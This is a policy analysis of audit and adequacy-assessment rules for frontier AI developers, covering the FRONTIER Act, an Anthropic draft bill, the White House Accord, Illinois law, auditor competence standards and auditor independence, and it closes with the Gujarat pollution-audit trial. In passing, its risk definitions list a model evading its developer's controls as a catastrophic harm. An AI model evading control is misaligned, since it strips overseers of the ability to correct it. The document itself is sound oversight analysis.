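The FRONTIER Act would create a national version of the Illinois audit and add an adequacy assessment for the very largest developers. The bill has five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It comes from a broader package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

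The bill has not become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in the House committees that received it on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

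#### Which developers it covers

The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but tests both revenue and AI spending, each measured over the previous 36 months. A start-up that had $60 million in revenue in that time and spent $1.5 billion on AI would need a federal compliance audit but not an Illinois one. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent only $800 million on AI over the three years would need the Illinois audit but not the federal one. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

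#### The compliance audit

A large developer would have to hire its first auditor within a year of the bill's enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as a large developer, whichever is later. As in Illinois, the developer would receive the report and have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in.

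The bill's clauses on redaction conflict. One gives the Under Secretary access, on request, to a redacted version of the audit report. Another requires a developer that redacts any publication under the same section to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Read literally, the second clause covers the audit report, so the Under Secretary would have no use for the redacted version. The sponsors should clarify whether the government gets the auditor's full report.

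The penalties are much heavier than in Illinois. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation. If the developer in the example left its model untested for 60 days after release, it could owe $60 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to make the developer follow its framework, which might mean withdrawing the model until it is tested.

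#### The adequacy test

The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to apply the bill's adequacy test, under which a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The simplest way to express this is in expected values:

(probability of benefit × size of benefit) > (probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe)

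Say a model is almost certain to bring $20 billion in benefits, and its safeguards leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected harm is $25 billion and the model fails. An assessor probably couldn't reliably tell those two cases apart, because there is no record of such disasters to estimate the probability from.

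The test also permits more risk from a more useful model. If the benefits doubled to $40 billion, the chance of the pandemic could rise to almost 1 in 250 and the model would still pass. A model can pass even without a further safeguard that would be worth its cost. Spending $100 million to halve the original 1 in 1,000 chance would avert $5 billion in expected harm, but the test does not require it. An assessor could still recommend the safeguard.

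The comparison also appears to include a wider range of benefits than of risks. The bill doesn't define "benefits", so small conveniences for millions of users presumably count. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Thousands of separate small frauds would not count. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of enactment. These could specify how assessors should estimate benefits and risks, but they would not change the statutory comparison.

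#### Reports and corrective action

A developer's duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that can take on a client, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. If the Under Secretary takes the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and the first assessment takes six months, the first report would arrive about two years after enactment, plus the time it takes to license an IVO.

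After that, the IVO reports at least every six months, and covers the developer's internal use of its models as well as public releases. Each report starts a timetable:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections |
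| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary the key findings and the opinion, and publishes a redacted report with a summary |

Because the report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, the developer can't withhold a bad result or redact the government's copy, though the bill doesn't stop it from commenting on drafts. The developer does redact the public version. If a federal or participating state official thinks it removed too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days.

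The IVO must also send a supplementary report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because a model has shown a new capability. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections.

The timetable does not oblige the developer to make the recommended changes. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists the violations that can lead to a fine of up to $1 million a day, including failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a required report and misrepresenting the facts. The list does not include failing the assessment or ignoring the recommendations. A developer could apparently submit an honest plan every six months, receive an opinion each time that the plan is inadequate, and never owe a fine under these provisions.

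The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap through the rules the bill calls for on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But the bill puts these among the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and its list of violations does not mention them, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that broke one.

#### Emergency orders and the courts

The government's strongest power is to suspend a model. An IVO that finds a failure posing an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and can also do so without a referral.

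The first step is a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the risk is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it based on new findings.

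If the developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain to issue the final order before the provisional order lapses. A Secretary who misses that deadline cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional claims. Challenges then go to the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court pauses it. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates one can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

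The government's power to act on a bad adequacy report therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a broad reading, the *risk* must be present but the disaster can be years away, so almost any seriously inadequate safeguard would qualify. On a narrow reading, which is closer to the ordinary sense of the word, the disaster itself must be near, so many developers could fail the assessment without giving the Secretary grounds to act. The sponsors could settle the question by adding a sentence to the definition.

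### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have independent evaluators periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need the licence that the FRONTIER Act requires.

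Anthropic's wording would require an evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, but counts from when the IVO determines that the risk exists. Under Anthropic's wording, an evaluator who discovered the risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait nearly two months to report it.

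The larger difference is who decides whether to block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model under Anthropic's draft only by showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act has similar thresholds, but under it the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the decision afterwards.

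The FRONTIER Act's short provisional order seems a better way to handle irreversible releases than requiring the government to win a lawsuit before it acts. A judge needs time to understand the evidence, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and people have downloaded them, no order can recall them. Going to court first is still a reasonable position, because a mistaken block could cost a company billions and an official might use the power against a company that the administration dislikes. But the Act limits how long a mistaken or abusive order can last.

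Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, that it arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. The second criticism also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, because its emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

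An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Anthropic also promised a revision, but the wording it called "not precise enough" was the part that would override some state laws, and rewriting that part would not address the objection about courts.

### The White House Accord

The fastest timetable comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House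 announced both deadlines on 3 December.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has set the minimum standards. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works, but could not yet say whether the company's controls meet the minimum. Companies will also find it harder to choose well, because they can't know whether a firm is competent to check controls that nobody has specified.

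The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a date or receives a bad report does not violate any statutory audit requirement. The government can still criticise the company publicly, which may matter to companies that want government contracts or goodwill. The Accord could also help Illinois, because if the auditors start work in early 2027, they will have about a year of practice before the state's audit requirement takes effect.

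### Objections from industry and safety advocates

Companies often object that state laws force them to satisfy many different rules. Levi and colleagues, who write for a corporate law firm, describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, instead calls the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonised and thinks that together they amount to a de facto national standard. Only one of the three laws so far requires audits, so developers do not yet face conflicting audit rules from these states, but they could if other states wrote their own.

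Illinois has partly prepared for a federal law. Its emergency management agency is to designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state law on incident reporting and independent audits. A developer may then comply with the state law by following those rules, but if the developer breaks them, it also violates the state law.

The FRONTIER Act goes further and stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding third-party audits. "New" could mean duties that a state creates after the federal law, or any duties beyond the federal ones. On the second reading, Illinois would probably lose at least the parts of its audit that go beyond the federal one, such as the check on public statements. The restriction has no end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that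 an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for only three years. At the signing, Pritzker told Capitol News Illinois and other reporters that Congress ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, which is the main argument for letting states act in the meantime.

Companies also object to the cost and the risk of slowing innovation. The sponsors reply that the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on a handful of companies. The cost objection is weak for companies of this size. Even if an audit cost $1 million, well above the US Chamber of Commerce's estimate, that would be only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company Illinois covers. Twice-yearly adequacy assessments would surely cost more, but they apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The time senior safety staff spend answering auditors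 may be a greater burden than the fee.

A safety group, by contrast, told Roll Call that the June draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. The same complaint applies to every instrument in the table, since a developer can release a model before any auditor has looked at it. One reply, based on the previous section, is that immature audits are better at finding problems than at clearing models for release. This reply works only if someone can make the developer fix the problems the auditor finds. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, however weak that framework is. The FRONTIER Act would also reach weak frameworks, and it would answer the complaint much better if failing to carry out the IVO's corrections were a finable violation.

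## Auditor competence

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require the auditor to be competent, but don't say what that means. A workable definition is that an auditor is competent for an audit if they can correctly judge whether its subject meets its criteria. A competent auditor with full access and no wish to please the client will fail most unsafe systems and few safe ones. Degrees, licences and certificates are only evidence of this ability, since some people who hold them lack it and some capable auditors have none.

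The competence an auditor needs depends on the audit's criteria as well as its subject. Suppose 40 men and 40 women applied for a job, and the hiring tool selected 20 of the men and 15 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.75. If the criterion is the city's limit of 0.8, the auditor needs only arithmetic to report correctly that the tool fails. If the criterion is that the tool treats men and women alike, the auditor needs statistics. With groups this small, a tool that gave every applicant the same 45% chance would still produce a ratio below 0.8 by chance about a third of the time. With 200 men and 200 women, that would happen only about 4% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know this is competent only for the first audit, even though both audits use the same tool and data.

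### The skills an audit needs

Most AI audits need at least six kinds of skill. For each skill, the table gives a question it helps to answer about the hiring tool and another about a frontier developer that has promised to test whether its models can help users with biological weapons.

| Skill | Hiring tool | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and statistics | Is the gap between groups larger than chance would produce? | Does a low score mean the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out? |
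| Test design | Do the test applications resemble real ones? | Do the tests cover the help an attacker would need? |
| Security | Could someone have altered the logs? | Could someone steal the model's weights? |
| Domain of use | Do the scores predict performance in the job? | Which steps in making a weapon are hardest? |
| Law | Which applicants does the rule cover? | Does a late test violate the law? |
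| Audit method | Did the employer hand over every application? | Did the developer test the version that it released? |

Hardly anyone has all six, so a team usually has to cover them together. The most detailed rules on how a team may divide them are in ISO/IEC 42006, a standard from two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2025). It applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes a company uses to govern its AI. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets the criteria for those systems.

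Under ISO/IEC 42006, every auditor on the team must know general AI concepts, auditing principles, ISO/IEC 42001, and the usual technology and risks of the client's business. Team members can divide the more specialised knowledge among themselves, such as machine learning methods, software development, impact assessment, data quality and bias. Together, they must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that should have prevented it.

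The common core matters because specialists have to use each other's findings. If a biologist on the team thinks a test was too easy, the lead auditor must understand the objection well enough to decide whether it changes the conclusion. A lead auditor who can't do that may leave the objection out of the report or put it in an appendix, where officials are likely to miss it.

ISO/IEC apply much the same requirements to the people who review the audit report and those who handle appeals. The person who makes the final decision on a certificate can have more general knowledge, provided a different employee reviewed the report. Without these requirements, a certification body could send out an excellent team and then let someone who didn't understand its findings overrule it.

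### How the rules test competence

The rules differ most in who decides that an auditor is competent.

| Rule | Who decides | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit and FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer, when it hires the auditor | "Demonstrated competence" |
| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, before granting a licence | A plan of methods, metrics and staff |
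| EU AI Act | A national authority, before designating a notified body | Staff and expertise for particular types of AI system |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | An accreditation body | Knowledge, training and experience of auditors |
| White House Accord | The developer | Nothing specified |

#### "Demonstrated competence"

The competence clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* is almost identical to the one for compliance audits in the U.S. House of Representatives bill. Both require auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

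Neither clause specifies to whom the auditor must demonstrate competence. In practice the developer will judge this, and it may accept a weak auditor. The Illinois Attorney General could sue afterwards, arguing that a check by an incompetent firm is not the audit the law requires. However, the report must name the audit personnel but need not give their qualifications, so the Attorney General might have little more than names to start from.

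Another gap is that the clause requires the firm to have *experience* employing or hiring experts, but does not expressly require any of them to work on this audit. A firm that hired a frontier safety specialist for another client two years ago could claim to meet that requirement, though a court might still find that the firm was not competent to perform the audit. Requiring the expertise on the audit team itself would be simpler.

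Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that Illinois has no licence, certification or registry for auditors of AI developers, and no board to discipline them. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they would probably gain from a more formal profession, but their description of the law is accurate.

Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, notes in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, so two developers could keep the same commitment with very different degrees of rigour. This gap matters immediately because the six companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

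#### Licensing a plan

For adequacy assessments, the FRONTIER Act takes a much stricter approach. An organisation that wants to become a licensed IVO must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan has to set out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods that the applicant will use to judge a developer's framework and safeguards
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer has made them
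- how it will keep its methods up to date as frontier models change
- any subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of the staff and subcontractors who will do the work

The Under Secretary can form expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licences. For example, a panel on biological weapons could reject a plan whose biology tests were too easy, even if the rest of the plan was good.

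This review of an applicant's plan comes closer than the other rules to testing competence as defined above, because the Under Secretary looks at the methods for this subject and these criteria. The main weakness is that the bill does not list past results or a trial audit among the required submissions, so an organisation could get a licence with a well-written plan and then carry it out badly. The Under Secretary could by rule add a practical test in which applicants receive the records of an imaginary developer with, say, 20 planted faults. The share they found would be a direct, if rough, measure of their ability.

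The required finding is also oddly strong, since the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No assessor can ensure that, because the developer controls the model and may ignore the assessor's advice. Read literally, the test might leave nobody eligible for a licence. The Under Secretary would presumably interpret it as requiring that the plan reliably detect inadequate safeguards.

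#### Notified bodies in the EU

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available. These staff must have knowledge and experience of the relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements. The body must also be able to evaluate work that others do on its behalf. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, each member state's notifying authority is responsible for assessing, designating and monitoring these bodies.

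The 2026 amendments added Annex XIV, a list of codes for types of AI system, and a body may assess only the types for which the authority has designated it. For example, a body designated only for biometric systems could not certify software that reads medical scans. The US rules for compliance audits have no equivalent limit.

The EU has also tried to make designation quicker. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets a body use a single application for the AI Act and a product law, such as the medical device rules, where the product law provides for one. A body already designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. The stated aim is to save effort while keeping the same level of scrutiny. Whether scrutiny stays the same depends on the authorities, because a body with 20 years' experience of pacemakers may know very little about training data. Guidelines on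 the competences these bodies need are still only planned, according to a list published by IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

#### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006 gives numbers where the laws give adjectives. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a minimum of one year's work connected with AI
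- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten audit days, or three management system audits, within the last five years and under a more experienced auditor

An auditor must also keep their knowledge current. A team leader must have actively participated in every stage of at least three audits.

Someone could meet all these minimums without ever training or testing a model. Data protection work counts towards the four years, and the earlier audits can cover quality management or information security. The certification body must also check the person's knowledge of AI, so this candidate might still fail.

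Vaguer rules are harder to interpret. The equivalent standard for information security auditors once required four years of experience and now requires only "sufficient" experience. Someone then asked European Accreditation, an association of accreditation bodies, whether six months or a year would be enough. A fixed number will exclude some able people and admit some poor ones, but different accreditors will apply it in the same way.

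Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an auditing body is competent for a defined task. The Indian accreditor NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) lists the requirements clause by clause. Probably the most valuable one, which comes from the general standard for certification bodies, requires the body to demonstrate that its methods for evaluating its own auditors are effective. A body that gives its auditors an exam would therefore need some evidence that those who pass do better audits. Few employers could produce such evidence, and a review of documents may not reveal whether the evidence is any good.

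Even a competent ISO/IEC 42001 auditor draws conclusions only about the management system. The certificate must state that it does not authorise product labelling. If the vendor of the hiring tool holds this certificate, an accredited body has found that the vendor has suitable processes for governing its AI, but not that the tool selects men and women at similar rates.

### What personal certificates show

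Individuals can also earn certificates in AI auditing. ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an audit qualification. Its multiple-choice exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria for AI and trains and examines people on them. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* has separate certificates for lead auditors, who check AI management systems, and lead implementers, who set them up.

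Certifications are useful mainly as evidence that an auditor has the basic knowledge all auditors should share. Someone who has passed a decent exam probably knows what a training set is and why an auditor keeps records, and can follow what the specialists on a team are saying.

An exam shows much less about whether someone who passed it can find a fault that nobody has pointed out. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas the auditor in the hiring example had to notice that 150 applications were missing. A multiple-choice exam also can't show that someone can design a test for a new model, judge a chemistry assistant's answers, or stand up to a client who disputes a finding.

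GSDC's *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, a marketing document, describes five stages towards becoming a "recognised" auditor, each achievable "in weeks, not years". An accredited certification body could not use a newcomer who had completed only these stages, because ISO/IEC 42006 would still require the four years of work and the supervised audits. The standard lists recognised qualifications as one kind of evidence, alongside training, professional development records, registration and audits witnessed by another competent auditor. But a developer in Illinois could accept the certificate without further evidence, since the law doesn't specify which credentials count.

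### Three hard cases

#### An accounting firm with no machine learning staff

Such a firm could competently audit parts of a frontier developer's compliance. It could establish whether the developer appointed the senior officer its framework promised, whether the board received its reports, and whether each required test was recorded. But it could not tell whether a test recorded as complete was a serious attempt to find dangerous abilities, so its conclusion on the whole framework would be unreliable, however good its procedures were.

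Malackowski and Malackowski expect the large firms to hire technical talent easily but to have more trouble fitting it into an audit method that meets professional standards. Desai describes an existing attempt to combine technical testing with accountants' audit work, offered jointly by the American accountants' institute AICPA and the organisation AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with a certification that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

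#### A research group that knows one risk well

Suppose a group of virologists and machine learning researchers has tested many models for their ability to help people make biological weapons, but has never done an audit. In March, the group tests a model supplied by the developer and finds its safeguards strong. In April, the developer releases a version with extra training. The group's finding about the March version may be excellent, but an experienced auditor would have asked for proof that the released version was the same as the one tested.

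The group is competent to evaluate the March model but not, by itself, to audit the developer's compliance. It would make a very good subcontractor. The FRONTIER Act allows an IVO to give part of an assessment to a specialised organisation if the IVO remains fully responsible and the subcontractor meets the same rules on staff qualifications. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids outsourcing, but it allows a certification body to bring in individual outside auditors and experts.

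#### A bias specialist judging biological safeguards

Credentials are most likely to mislead regulators when an auditor's expertise is in a different area from the one being audited. An auditor with no expertise in biology may still have a doctorate in machine learning, an audit certificate and ten years of respected work on hiring tools. Suppose a developer sent its model 500 dangerous biology requests and the model refused 490. This auditor could correctly calculate that the refusal rate on such requests is probably between 96% and 99%. But the audit's conclusion depends on whether the other ten answers contained textbook facts or the hardest step in making a weapon, and the auditor couldn't tell which.

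The specialist could still be useful on a team with a biologist, but would be incompetent for this audit as the only expert. The "demonstrated competence" clauses might not prevent the appointment if the specialist's firm had once employed frontier safety experts. A panel on biological risk that examined an IVO's staff list would be more likely to notice the problem.

### How many qualified auditors there are

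Nobody can give a meaningful figure for how many people are qualified to audit frontier developers, because without a licence or register there is no agreed list to count. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist".

Qualified auditors appear to be scarce. ISO/IEC 42006 calls for team leaders to learn under someone who has already done at least three audits of AI management systems. Until the end of 2027 at the latest, it accepts three information security audits instead, which suggests that too few people may have had the AI audit experience in 2025. In Europe, the shortage also concerns organisations. *Notified bodies highlight issue that could 'massively hinder' AI regulation* (Taylor, 2025) reported a warning from Team-NB that too few notified bodies would be available to review AI devices.

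An experience requirement could worsen the shortage of auditors for frontier developers, because there are so few developers to audit. Suppose a lead auditor needed three earlier frontier audits, and six developers each had one audit a year with one trainee on the team. The field would then produce two new lead auditors a year. Three trainees on each team would raise that to six, but developers may not want to give more outsiders access to confidential information.

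According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, three industry groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress) argued against the Illinois bill by calling its audit requirement premature, partly because no certified auditors existed. The Center replies that the requirement starts only in 2028, which leaves time to prepare. An audit firm can recruit specialists and practise in the roughly 18 months between the Governor's signature and that start date, but a beginner cannot gain four years of experience, so the first auditors will mostly be people who already work in auditing or AI safety.

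### Do strict credentials do more harm than good?

One argument against strict credentials is that if only a few firms qualify, audits become slow and expensive, and large developers will get the first appointments. Desai, who favours minimum qualifications, also warns against a process too expensive for smaller developers. Where products need an audit before they can be sold, a shortage of auditors keeps safe products off the market along with unsafe ones.

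Qualification requirements can also exclude people with relevant expertise. A disability organisation may know better than any engineer how a hiring tool fails applicants with a speech impairment, but its staff are unlikely to have four years' experience in information technology. The journalists who found racial bias in COMPAS did not need an auditor's licence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, which might well happen if all auditors came from cybersecurity and accounting.

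The usual reply is that weak auditors reduce the value of everyone's reports. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. In the example of the 1,000 systems, suppose half of the audits come from auditors who catch 80% of unsafe systems and half from auditors who catch 20%, and the official can't tell which is which. About 5.5% of the systems that pass will be unsafe. That is above the break-even point of 4.8%, so the official should stop relying on any of the passes, even those from good auditors. The official can rely on the passes only if weak auditors do less than about 38% of the audits.

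This reply makes a strong case about who should sign the report, though it also suits established audit firms, which would face less competition. It doesn't justify excluding the disability organisation from the audit. The organisation could help choose the criteria, suggest tests and comment on the findings, while a qualified lead auditor remains responsible for the conclusion. Rules for auditors could require this involvement for systems that affect the public, and should require that participants be paid for their time, since a small charity can't be expected to do the work for free.

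Tiered accreditation could also ease the shortage by letting new firms start with simpler audits and move up as they show good results. The FRONTIER Act already has two tiers of a kind, because IVOs need a licence and compliance auditors do not. A finer scheme could use the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose and limit new firms to the lower ones.

Accreditation should be divided by subject as well as by tier. A bias specialist might deserve the top tier for hiring tools and no accreditation for biological safeguards. The EU's codes handle this better because they limit a body to particular types of system. A good scheme would combine the two by recording which subjects each auditor may audit and how much confidence they may offer in each.

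## Auditor independence

An auditor is independent of the auditee when no tie between them would let the auditor gain from a favourable conclusion. This definition concerns the auditor's incentives, which do not determine whether the auditor is honest or careful. Many auditors with a motive to please the client still report the truth. But an official can find out who pays an auditor, and has no comparable way to find out how honest the auditor is.

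Ties can arise at four points:

- *Appointment*: the auditee chooses the auditor and can replace it.
- *Payment*: the auditor's income comes from the auditee, and depends on the result now or later.
- *Career*: the auditor's staff used to work for the auditee, hope to work there, or have friends and partners who do.
- *Method*: the auditee decides which tests, tools and records the auditor uses. Agreeing with the developer's own tests then costs the auditor nothing, while disagreeing means building new ones.

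An auditor can be free of one tie to a developer and still have another. A university that audits a developer without charge has no payment tie, but the students who do the work may want jobs at the developer.

An auditor's most common tie to a developer is probably the hope of being hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $400,000 a year in profit from a developer, and a favourable report raises the auditor's chance of keeping the client for the next five years from 40% to 90%. On average, the favourable report is worth an extra $1 million (0.5 × 5 × $400,000), or two and a half times this year's profit. This incentive exists even if the developer promises nothing, because the auditor can work it out.

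### What the clauses forbid

The Illinois General Assembly bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay a fee, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. The U.S. House of Representatives bill repeats both rules almost word for word for its compliance audit. The bill sets a broader condition for the licensed IVOs that assess adequacy. The Under Secretary must find that an applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" before granting it a licence.

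The auditor who hopes to be rehired does quite well under these rules:

| Clause | Applies to | Does this auditor pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No financial interest in the other party | Illinois audit, federal compliance audit | Probably |
| No payment that depends on results | Illinois audit, federal compliance audit | Yes, unless the developer promises renewal for a good report |
| Independence from the AI industry | IVO licence | Unclear, and no on a strict reading if most of its income comes from developers |

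A court would probably read "financial interest" as meaning shares, loans and the like, and not the prospect of a future contract. A future contract is a financial interest in the everyday sense, but if hoping for a fee counted, receiving one should count too, and both texts allow fees. The rule on results covers this year's fee, while the $1 million in the example comes from later years. The audit clauses in both texts don't limit how often a developer may rehire the same auditor.

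The clauses also mostly require only disclosure of career ties. The report must list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit, but a lead auditor whose spouse works for the developer can apparently still sign it. Neither text expressly stops a firm from designing a developer's controls one year and auditing them the next. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, cites this as a case where the auditor's objectivity deserves scrutiny. The White House Accord is even looser, since it calls for independent assessments but, as Desai points out, doesn't define independence or set rules for handling conflicts.

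Independence from a whole industry is a much stronger condition, because it also excludes an auditor who is lenient with one developer to attract others. It is hard to meet because the bill has each developer hire its own IVO, so an IVO that does only this work would get all its income from the industry. A large accounting firm might get 1% of its income from AI developers, but it may also sell them tax advice and use their products throughout its business. The Under Secretary would have to decide in the licensing rules how much dependence to allow, for example by capping the share of an IVO's income from any one developer.

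The bill bans fees that depend on results only in its section on compliance audits, and its section on IVOs doesn't mention fees. The Under Secretary could fill this gap too, since the licensing rules must cover conflicts of interest and funding. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

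One licensing rule discourages leniency. The Under Secretary must be able to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. For example, an IVO whose licence is worth $10 million in future profit should refuse to gain $1 million from a false pass if it sees more than a 10% chance that someone will discover the fault. The threat of losing the licence has to provide most of the deterrence, because the bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes they fail to foresee, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

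### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditor payment and appointment comes from audits of factory pollution in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Unlike Illinois, Gujarat required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off an auditor for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.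 Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that an honest one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

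- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

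Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' accuracy in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, by repeat check | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, by auditor's report | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
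| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported, at most | 35% | 86% |

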